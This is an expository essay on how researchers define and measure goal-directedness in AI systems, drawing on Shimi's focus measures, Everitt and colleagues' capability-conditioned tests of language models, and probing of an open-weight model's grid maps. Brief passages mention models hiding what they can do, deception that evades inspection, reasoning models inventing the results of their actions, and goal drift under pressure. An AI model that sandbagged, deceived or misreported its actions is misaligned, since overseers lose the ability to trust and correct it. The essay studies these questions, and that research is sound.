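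Michele Campolo described a case in which different goals produce nearly the same policy. In a corridor of 1,000 squares, a mouse can either step forward or return to the start. We train one mouse to reach square 500 and another to reach square 501. They act differently only on square 500, where the first turns back and the second goes on. Each mouse therefore has almost maximal focus on the other's goal, although the first never reaches square 501. Shimi tentatively replied that we may be unable to tell the two goals apart by behaviour. But their behaviour does differ on square 500, and that difference determines whether they reach square 501. The problem seems to be that the measure of focus gives all 1,000 squares the same weight.

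Joe Collman pointed out that a system focused on fetching bananas would also have maximal focus on the goal "fetch bananas or beat me at chess". Collman suggested testing the system in many environments, including one with no bananas and a chess position that it could win in one move. A system that really had the combined goal would make the move.

Shimi's later post, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, covers many environments from the start. A goal now specifies, for each environment, which states count as reaching it. The goal must also have a shorter description than the system's policy. This requirement excludes tailored goals, much as Kosoy's definition does. Focus becomes four numbers between 0 and 1, one of which just records the goal's complexity.

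Another of the numbers, generalisation, measures how reliably the system reaches the goal. In each environment, we take the share of starting points from which the system gets there, leaving out those from which nobody could. We then subtract 1/m, where m is the number of steps a random walker needs to have a certain chance of being at the goal. Suppose a mouse always finds the cheese in a tiny box, where a random walker would need 2 steps, and finds it from 8 of 10 starting points in a maze where a random walker would need 100. Its generalisation is:

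[ (1 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.01) ] / 2 = 0.645

Always finding the cheese in the box is weaker grounds for attributing that goal to an agent than finding it less reliably in the maze, because the task is so easy in the box.

Efficiency is the number of steps in the best route divided by the number the system takes, measured only on trips where it succeeds. If the mouse takes 16 steps where 12 would do, its efficiency on that trip is 0.75.

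Explainability measures how far the system's actions resemble those of a policy that someone trained for the goal. That policy needn't be the best one, but it has to do some number of times better than chance, and Shimi admits to having no idea how to choose the number. It comes with a value function, which assigns a value to each action in each state. At every step, we calculate how far the system's action falls short:

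shortfall = (value of the best action − value of the action taken) / value of the best action

If the best action is worth 10 and the mouse takes one worth 9, the shortfall is 0.1. A mouse with that average shortfall has an explainability of 0.9. We can compare that score with how often a simple mechanical rule predicts the mouse's actions, much as Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices.

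Shimi suggests choosing the goal that best represents a system mostly by generalisation, and requiring that goal to have perhaps twice the generalisation of its nearest rival. If no goal has such a lead, the system has no clear representative goal. Shimi thinks systems with one dominant goal are more likely to pose the dangers alignment researchers associate with goals.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that these formulas are arbitrary. For example, adding 90 to every value turns actions worth 10 and 9 into actions worth 100 and 99, which lowers the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises explainability from 0.9 to 0.99. But the mouse hasn't changed, and neither has the goal, since adding a constant to every value leaves all preferences the same. Multiplying the values by 10 would not change the shortfall, because the factor cancels. MEG stays the same when a constant is added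 to every value.

Shimi could easily repair this formula, but Wentworth's objection applies more widely. If several plausible formulas for measuring a concept disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and we don't yet understand the concept well enough to say which. Until we do, Wentworth argues, we have only proxies for it, just as the number of times a person presses an approval button is a proxy for how good an AI system's actions are. Proxies fail when people optimise for them. A team that rewarded a system for high explainability could get nothing more than a large constant in the system's value function.

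Shimi agreed after a private conversation with Wentworth. As Shimi put it afterwards, arguments for a definition are like equations that the right formula has to satisfy. If many formulas satisfy them, it's misleading to present one as the solution. Shimi went back to look for arguments that would leave only one formula, and by August 2021 was citing the post as an example of rushing into mathematics too soon.

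It can be reasonable to demand a unique formula for a vague concept, because other concepts have met that demand. There are many ways to measure how spread out a set of numbers is, but according to the central limit theorem, variance is exactly what determines the spread of a sum of many independent random quantities, so no other measure will do for that purpose. No comparable theorem singles out a measure of goal-directedness. Different purposes, such as predicting a system or deciding how much to trust it, may call for different measures.

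### How much of its ability an agent uses

Generalisation and efficiency both fall if a system lacks ability, even if it's doing its best. Everitt and colleagues try to remove the effect of ability by comparing an agent with the best that it could have done itself. Write R for the return, which is the total reward an agent collects on a task. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness is:

GD = (E[R of the agent] − E[R of a random policy]) / (E[R of the best policy within the agent's abilities] − E[R of a random policy])

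A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means that the estimate of the agent's abilities was too low. Adding a constant to the return does not change the score, because the constant cancels in both differences, so this measure also passes Wentworth's test.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, with every height in that range equally likely. With four blocks to choose from, picking two at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, while always picking the two tallest gives 17. Imagine a language model that measures well enough to average 16.8 centimetres but actually averages 16.2:

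GD = (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67

A second model measures badly and could average at most 16 centimetres. Its towers do average 16 centimetres, so its GD is 1. It is more goal-directed than the other model, even though its towers are shorter, because it makes full use of its abilities.

The experiments took place in a simulated world of blocks. A model could pick up, stack or measure blocks, and could think in writing before each action. Measurements had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height, and a model could take any number of them. The models had both pieces of information. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error, so a model with the goal of building a tall tower has good reason to measure the likely candidates more than once.

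In addition to this "information gathering" task, Everitt and colleagues used three others:

- In the "cognitive effort" task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. With five blocks there are 15 ways to do this, and a model that wants the best has to think through them all.
- In "plan and execute", the model also has to build the towers. One time in five the world replaces its action with a random one, and one time in five it receives a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
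- The combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

The denominator of the formula requires an estimate of what each model is able to do, and Everitt and colleagues got this from smaller tests. For the two-block tower, they asked the model only to find the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated what a model with those errors would achieve if it used its ability fully:

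1. Take a set of block heights from the real experiment.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the model's results on the small test.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Pick two blocks at random, and record their combined height as the baseline.

They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. For the harder tasks, they also tested how many arrangements a model could think of, how accurately it could work out the height of a tower, whether it could pick the best arrangement from a list, and whether it could build a specified arrangement.

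They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the results of their actions, which made systematic testing difficult.

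Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring, though by too little to be sure. The clearest sign that models were underusing their abilities was that every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. Then it wrote "for now, I'll proceed" and built towers that weren't the best available.

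A model can have good reason to take fewer measurements. In another published run, the same model measured four blocks once each, saw that two were probably taller, and measured only those two another three times. It built the tallest possible tower, and measuring the short blocks more carefully would have been pointless because their exact heights didn't matter. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that measuring less might have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most didn't. GD depends on the height of the towers, not the number of measurements, so it doesn't penalise a sensible shortcut.

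Another possible explanation is that models perform worse as the text they work from gets longer. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through all the subtasks in one continuous conversation, which made the text at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length doesn't explain most of the loss in performance. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

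Goal-directedness (GD) differed clearly from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they built as well there as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower GD because they were nearly perfect in the building test but did no better than the others on the full task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two other tests gave similar rankings. In one, a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The other counted the measurements a model took when its only task was to find one block's height. Each test had exceptions among the Gemini models. Everitt and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. That seems reasonable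 for tasks with blocks, but they say that establishing it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its abilities allowed. Prompts had a stronger effect in *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of how far models drift from an assigned goal. Models managing a portfolio of shares were instructed to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and faced pressure to do otherwise. All four models drifted significantly less when explicitly instructed to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore any others. The two findings are compatible, because an instruction to ignore competing goals specifies which goal has priority, while "really go for it" doesn't.

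All the models that Everitt and colleagues tested are now old, and nobody seems to have published a replication on newer ones. The nearest recent evidence is from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models on a task in which participants choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or did surprisingly badly. Because the models were choosing goals rather than pursuing an assigned one, this tells us little about whether newer models would measure their blocks more carefully.

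The method also relies on the models trying hard in the small tests. Suppose the model that averages 16.2 centimetres had been just as careless when measuring a single block. Its estimated ability would also have been 16.2, and its GD would have been 1. A model that is equally lazy at everything therefore looks fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones, and point out that the models did better on the small ones. This shows that the models tried harder on the small tasks, but they may still not have tried as hard as they could.

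A further assumption is that the model understands how the small tasks fit together. Otherwise a low score could reflect a lack of planning ability. The models' written reasoning suggests that they nearly always understood this, though on three of the four tasks all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

### Trying hard and failing

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the way that capacity shows on a particular occasion. Performance can fall short of competence for reasons unrelated to effort. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires but still assign a higher probability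 to the right answer than to the wrong one.

Researchers who test AI systems draw a related distinction between capability and propensity, which *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes as what a model can do and what it tends to choose. The two are easy to confuse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises many tests of propensity for mixing situations of different difficulty. For example, how often a model gives up in a test might depend mostly on how many of the tasks were too hard for it.

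Two hypothetical chess players, who each play ten opponents of varying strength, illustrate how the accounts differ. The first is a beginner who thinks hard about every move, could win at most three games, and wins three. The second is an expert who hardly looks at the board, could win nine, and wins six. Someone who moved at random would win none.

| Measure | Beginner who tries hard | Expert who hardly tries |
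|---|---|---|
| Steiner's competence | High if "wants to win" predicts the beginner's moves, including those in lost games | Probably higher, since even casual expert moves are closer to what the goal predicts |
| Generalisation (before the correction for easy goals) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Efficiency | Depends only on the three games won | Depends only on the six games won |
| Explainability | High if the beginner's mistakes cost little | Probably higher, since the expert's mistakes cost less |
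| Capability-conditioned goal-directedness | 3/3 = 1 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

Only Everitt and colleagues' measure clearly ranks the beginner above the expert. The others measure how much evidence of the goal a player's moves provide, and strong play tends to provide more. That is fine for predicting the next move, but to judge who is trying harder, we need to estimate what each player could have done.

The advantage disappears if the beginner faces only grandmasters. Neither the beginner nor someone who moves at random then has any chance of winning, so the numerator and denominator of GD are both zero and the score is undefined. Steiner's measure and explainability still work, because they depend on the moves. A beginner who protects the king and takes undefended pieces is visibly trying to win, even while losing every game. We could make GD defined by counting the moves before checkmate, but then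 we'd be measuring the pursuit of a different goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that controlling for ability in this way could in theory deal with their examples of the stone and the black hole. The formula gives no result for the stone or the mouse, because in both cases the best policy is no better than a random one. This is the only reason it avoids calling them goal-directed.

Psychologists sometimes use impossible tasks. In the anagram persistence test, people try to form words from sets of letters, some of which don't make any word. Nobody can solve those sets, however able they are, so the time someone spends on them is evidence of effort. Such behaviour is harder to interpret in language models. Everitt and colleagues found that the weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and measured the same block over and over, which looks like persistence if we only count the measurements.

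Inability and unwillingness can also produce the same behaviour. In a comment on *Focus*, a researcher who writes as xuan separated an agent's skill at searching for a plan from the amount of searching it does. A skilled searcher who stops early and a poor one who searches for hours may choose the same moves, and then no formula can distinguish them by their moves alone.

A lazy expert and a beginner would behave differently in other circumstances, so a behavioural definition can still distinguish them. We might offer a large prize and see who improves, or break the game into small puzzles and see who solves them. Only the expert should do better on these tests. If the supposed expert solves no more puzzles than the beginner, the problem was probably a lack of skill rather than laziness.

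An agent that could pass such tests may fail them because it has a reason to hide what it can do. If it passes, that doesn't show it was simply lazy before. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring every block ten times. They compare this to animals, which always weigh the task in front of them against background goals such as saving energy. A model that stops measuring early may be putting less effort into the goal it was given because it is also pursuing one that isn't in its instructions.

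## Mistakes that come from false beliefs, and the case for looking inside

An agent can be capable of reaching its goal, try its hardest and still choose badly because it is wrong about the facts. Suppose an experimenter puts cheese in one of two dishes with tight lids, so that a mouse can't smell which one holds it. The cheese was in the left dish for a week. Yesterday the mouse watched the experimenter move it to the right dish, but today the mouse goes left.

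If the mouse has forgotten that the cheese was moved, going left is a good choice given its beliefs. Suppose getting the cheese is worth +1, missing it is worth −1, and the mouse believes with probability 0.9 that the cheese is in the left dish. Then the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 for going left and −0.8 for going right. But the cheese is actually in the right dish, so going left is certain to bring −1. An observer who compares the mouse's steps with the real position of the cheese will count the step left as evidence that the mouse doesn't want the cheese.

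By default, Dennett credits an agent with every relevant truth that its experience has made available. The mouse saw the cheese move, so this default would wrongly credit it with knowing that the cheese had moved. We have to infer both what the mouse believes and what it wants from the same behaviour.

### Attributing a belief and a goal together

The step to the left fits a mouse that wants the cheese and thinks it is on the left. It equally fits a mouse that wants to avoid the cheese and knows it is on the right. To choose between these explanations, we need some idea of what the mouse believes. Suppose we know that mice often forget a single exception to a long run, so we put the chance at 0.9 that this one thinks the cheese is on the left. Suppose also that we have no opinion yet about its goal, and that a mouse takes the step that better serves its goal, given its beliefs, 80 per cent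 of the time.

| Goal | Where it thinks the cheese is | Probability beforehand | Chance of stepping left | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | Left | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Get the cheese | Right | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Avoid the cheese | Left | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Avoid the cheese | Right | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.50, and the two rows for wanting the cheese make up 0.37 of that, so the probability that the mouse wants the cheese is now 0.74. If we had assumed that the mouse remembered the move, the same step would have lowered the probability to 0.2. If we had thought the two beliefs equally likely, the step would have left it at 0.5.

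The mouse lifts the lid on the left and finds nothing, so it must then think the cheese is on the right, whatever it thought before. If it then crosses to the right, the probability that it wants the cheese rises to 0.92.

Researchers who study how people read one another's minds call this kind of calculation Bayesian inverse planning. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a general formula for it. Leaving out the sum over states of the world that the observer can't see, it is:

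P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(first belief) × Π [ P(action | belief, goal) × P(next belief | observation) ]

A Boltzmann policy gives the probability of each action, as in MEG, except that the agent evaluates its options in the situation it believes it is in. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate the probability of each action given a goal and a belief.

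The last factor in the formula ties beliefs to what the agent has observed. McGregor and colleagues showed that any deterministic behaviour is optimal for some pair of goal and believed environment, so without this factor an observer could excuse every step away from the cheese by supposing a new false belief.

If we already know the goal, we can use behaviour to find the beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe goal, policy and world model as three things of which two let us work out the third. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result. Their method gives an agent a series of either-or goals and sees which half it goes for, since a competent agent will go for the half it is more likely to achieve. Suppose that, on goals with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is never less than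 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that its choices then reveal any transition probability P with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

On the icy floor, the probability that a mouse moves in the direction it chose is 0.75. If an agent can handle goals with 50 stages and δ is 0.04, we can estimate that probability to within 0.09 from its choices alone.

This recovers the true probabilities because the agent is good at its tasks. For an agent with false beliefs, Richens and colleagues instead assume that it does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model of the world*. The same procedure then returns that model, including its errors. But the agent must take on whatever goal we set, a requirement that language models meet better than mice do. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can learn nothing about these probabilities from even the best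 possible choices if the agent's goals concern only the next step.

An older theorem, by the statistician Leonard Savage, derives an agent's beliefs and utilities together from its choices, but it requires a consistency that most current AI systems lack. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that there are limits to how well we can predict an agent's actions in new situations from its behaviour alone, even if the agent acts on a world model. These limits are one reason to look for beliefs inside the system.

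### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, does this for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model was told to reach a goal in as few steps as possible on a grid drawn in text, with symbols for walls and open squares and letters for its own position and the goal. At every step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions.

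The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Their wall density ranged from 0, with no obstacles, to 1, a maze with no circular paths. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid. The model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Wall density made more difference than size, with the share of optimal moves falling from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent in mazes.

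They then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal, which left the length of the shortest route unchanged. None of these changes made a significant difference to how often the model reached the goal or chose an optimal move. A fixed habit of going right would have helped in some grids and hurt in their mirror images, so this result is fair evidence that the model was responding to the goal's location.

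Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3 per cent of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4 per cent of the time, against 75.5 per cent).

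Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. Another possibility is that the prompt's lengthy explanation of how keys open doors sometimes led the model to believe, falsely, that it needed the key. Telling the model outright that there is no door would help to separate these explanations. The 75 per cent figure also covers few moves, because 97.2 per cent of moves in the grids with no door were optimal. Some of the wrong moves would lead towards the key by chance.

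### Decoding the model's map

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations, the numbers that a network computes in each layer as it processes text. They recorded them at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether that square was a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent. Running the probe on every square produced a complete map.

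The maps were rough. On 11-by-11 grids, the probe labelled 75.7 per cent of squares correctly. It usually labelled the goal correctly but often labelled the neighbouring squares as the goal too, and it was poor at identifying walls. Its best single guess at the position of the goal or the agent was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. If the goal is directly to the model's right but the map shows it one row higher, for example, a step up is a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's suboptimal moves were optimal on the map.

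| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Suboptimal moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 60.1% |
| Density 0 | 100% | No mistakes |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
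| Density 1 (mazes) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial fraction of the failures. The table gives some reason for caution, because the map explains mistakes best where there are few walls and the model makes few mistakes. In mazes, where the model makes the most mistakes, the map explains little more than a third of them. If every wall density contributed equally many moves, the map would explain about half of all the mistakes.

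The decoded map can also make an optimal move look like a mistake. On 15-by-15 grids, 61.1 per cent of the moves that looked suboptimal on the map were optimal on the real grid, and on the smallest grids 86.6 per cent were. Overall, the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than they fit the map, so the model was apparently using information that the probe had missed, and some of the map's errors come from the probe. It would also help to know how often a randomly chosen wrong move would be optimal on the map.

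When Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the maps explained more of the model's moves than the real grid did. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty about where things are. They may be right, but allowing more candidate positions also makes almost any move easier to justify.

The model had the whole grid in its prompt, so unlike the forgetful mouse, it didn't lack information. One could describe its blurred map as a false belief or as an inability to read large grids.

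### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Finding a map in the activations doesn't show that the map guides the model's moves. To test this, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one grid into the model's processing of the other. If the activations at some layer guide the choice, the model should now make the move that suits the other grid. In 456 attempts at a single layer, the model never changed its move. Copying the activations at all layers together did change the move. But copying all the layers for the text of the grid comes close to showing the model the other grid, so the result tells us little about where the map is or how the model uses it.

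An overlapping team examined this gap more closely in a follow-up, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used the same model on a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door, and split the expected loss from a move into two parts. R is what the agent loses by not choosing the best move given its beliefs, and I is what it would gain from knowing the true situation before it chose.

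Suppose a mouse believes the cheese is on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. Given these beliefs, going left has an expected value of 0.4 and going right has an expected value of −0.4. A mouse that knew where the cheese was could be sure of getting 1, so I is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 whichever way the mouse goes. If it goes left, R is 0, and uncertainty accounts for the whole shortfall. If it goes right, R is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8, and its beliefs don't justify that choice if it wants the cheese.

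Okcu and colleagues decoded the model's beliefs with probes and estimated its values by fitting a Boltzmann model to its moves. R averaged 0.47 when they forced the model to answer without reasoning first, and 0.27 after it reasoned. The decoded beliefs became vaguer after reasoning, and I rose from 0.21 to 0.31. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on information it had already taken in, without giving it a more precise picture of the grid. But the fitted values predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, when guessing among four directions gets 25 per cent. Some of what looks like a failure to act on beliefs could therefore be a poor estimate of the model's values.

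In three cases that don't depend on those estimates, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately about the same grid. Its reported beliefs also didn't explain how its choice developed. In the decisions that Okcu and colleagues followed, its preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its answers about the grid switching between right and wrong.

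Changing the model's written reasoning had far more effect than changing its activations. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched to it when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. As they point out, this shows only that these edits couldn't control the model's choice, and the model may still use the information in those activations.

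### Is a goal something inside the system?

Adam Shimi, who proposed the measure of focus, originally argued that the definition of goal-directedness should not refer to a system's inner workings. Alignment researchers want to know whether goal-directed systems are less safe than others, and whether other systems could compete with them. Both safety and competitiveness depend only on what a system does. So if two systems behave identically in every possible situation, they should count as equally goal-directed, even if one is an enormous table of responses and the other has a little person inside. On this view, the inner workings still help us compute goal-directedness, because we usually have no other way to work out what a system would do, but they are not part of its definition.

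One reader replied with an analogy to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us judge whether they are safe to be near, though one of two equally angry people may be too tired to fight. But anger also makes people fantasise about punching someone, and people can pretend to be angry, so a behavioural definition would miss much of what anger is. Shimi answered that if a person would act exactly the same whether the anger was real or pretended, the difference doesn't matter for predicting a punch. The reader thought cases where real and pretended anger match so perfectly were too far from anything we will ever meet to shape an everyday concept.

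Another reader objected to the logic. Whether a driver is dangerous depends only on how they drive, but it doesn't follow that we should define drunkenness by driving. Drunkenness causes bad driving, and we can define it by blood alcohol. If goals cause behaviour, we can likewise define them by something inside the agent. This reader also argued that alignment needs a concept of goals that fits people, since alignment aims to build AI that does what humans want, and it is much less clear that we should define human wants by behaviour.

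The objection to the logic seems right, and Shimi conceded that the original argument probably fails, but still held that identical behaviour should mean identical goal-directedness. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi rejects the label of behaviourist. The intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires to a system, and we will probably need to know the system's structure, and perhaps what its training gave it reason to believe, to check whether it is goal-directed. Shimi still claims that researchers need to understand which range of behaviours they mean by goal-directedness, and that even a structural definition would have to produce that range.

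This position depends on distinguishing what a goal is from what counts as evidence for it. A behaviourist about goals can still scan a mouse's brain for clues about how it would behave in situations nobody has tried. Someone who thinks the goal is a state of the brain would disagree with the behaviourist only when the scan conflicts with the behaviour. If a scan showed a memory of cheese on the left in a mouse that never acted on it in any circumstances, the behaviourist would say we had misread the scan, and the other person would say the mouse had a belief it didn't use.

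The model that walked into walls isn't such a case, because answering a question about a wall is also behaviour. A behaviourist can agree that the model had the information and note that it showed in the model's answers but not in its moves.

A reader of Shimi's revised post asked about deception, since a system with a goal could behave in any way for a time. Shimi replied that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. The definition therefore still holds, because it includes what the system would do later. But this doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether to trust the system, and Shimi wasn't sure that anyone could detect deception by looking inside the system either.

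### Clean and messy goals

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* sets out the rival view with an analogy from computer science. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between states. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state, while in a nondeterministic one it may lead to several. Any nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same inputs, though this usually needs exponentially more states. The equivalent of a 20-state automaton may need over a million. We therefore can't tell which kind of machine we have from its inputs and outputs alone. We can call a machine *behaviourally* nondeterministic if that is the simpler description of what it does, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic.

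By analogy, an agent is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that optimises for that goal. The post conjectures that agents whose behaviour is goal-directed will usually be mechanistically goal-directed too, at least if their goals are complicated enough and their environments varied enough. It gives the example of two programs that solve mazes, one by systematic search and one by good rules of thumb. A reader pointed out that these would behave alike only in the mazes that someone had tested. This fits Shimi's position, because the difference in mechanism matters here through its effect on how the programs behave in untested mazes.

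In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that beliefs and goals can always be separated. He describes "clean" goal-directedness as a goal slot attached to a goal-pursuing engine, which includes the system's picture of the world and its ability to reason about means and ends. Changing the goal in the slot would make the same engine pursue something else. In "messy" goal-directedness, the apparent pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and beliefs are hard to distinguish from goals or abilities.

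Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in between. They can reason through tasks they have never seen before, but they also reach for a biscuit they didn't want until they passed the jar. Neither way of working is better in general. A bond trader with the right instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, and then do badly in a different market. Messy systems tend to be more brittle, but Carlsmith points to humans as proof that messiness doesn't make a system safe.

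In another of Carlsmith's examples, Bob cares deeply about animals and takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Fred is as strong and intelligent as Bob, but he doesn't care about animals and loves the work. Bob will probably be worse at the job, however hard he tries, because he is gentler when he pushes the animals into their cages and his horror distracts him. One could attribute his slowness to a lack of ability or to a competing goal. If his compassion is part of how he sees and handles the animals, there may be no further fact about which it is. An account that sorts every departure from a goal into false belief, inability or another goal assumes that these categories are more distinct than they are in Bob's mind.

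### What can go wrong when we look inside

Rajcic and Søgaard object to internal measures of goals as well as behavioural ones. Different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different mechanisms, so there may be no common trace to find. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is discouraging for reading goals from raw weights, but it doesn't rule out finding them in activations, which show what a network does with a particular input.

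Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. A mouse may learn to find cheese while representing only "something yellow". On this view, its goal is cheese because the yellow things around it are cheese, and a perfect scan of its brain would not reveal that.

The map that Arghal and colleagues decoded has a related limit. It shows roughly where the model takes the goal square to be, but a model instructed to avoid that square would presumably need to represent its position too. The map is therefore evidence of what the model believes, and we still need to look at its moves to infer what it is trying to do.

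Even a complete view of a network's inside may not settle which algorithm it is running. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They tested two different algorithms and found that, by the field's standard criteria, the network perfectly implemented both, each in several places.

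In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about a common test of whether a network implements an algorithm. The test takes the part of the network that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables, replaces its contents with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the translation between network and algorithm can be as complicated as we like, under fairly mild assumptions *any* algorithm passes this test on any network that solves the task. In their experiments, an algorithm for working out who received an object in a sentence passed perfectly even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

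The triviality argument therefore applies inside the system too, since we can find any algorithm in a network if we tailor the translation to that network. The remedy is also similar. We can allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. But Sutter and colleagues note that this assumes networks store information linearly, and that there is growing evidence they don't always. Arghal and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when a linear probe got only 39.1 per cent of squares right on 11-by-11 grids, against 75.7 per cent for a non-linear one. Their map therefore depends on the more permissive kind of translation. Training the non-linear probe on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the map comes from what the model has learned.

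## Telling a mistake from a different goal

Even if we can look inside a system, we still have to decide which of its failures are mistakes and which show that it wants something else. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats every hand Bob could hold except four tens. Four tens are unlikely, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and think from his confidence that he has them. These goals are opposites, since whatever Alice wins, Bob loses. If Bob does have four tens, the call fails as a way to win money but succeeds as a way to flatter him.

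It would help to see how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, or to find out whether her decision depends on the cards or on his manner. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting people like this already assumes a lot about how they try to get what they want. They argue that behaviour alone can't justify these assumptions, however much of it we observe.

### One policy, several explanations

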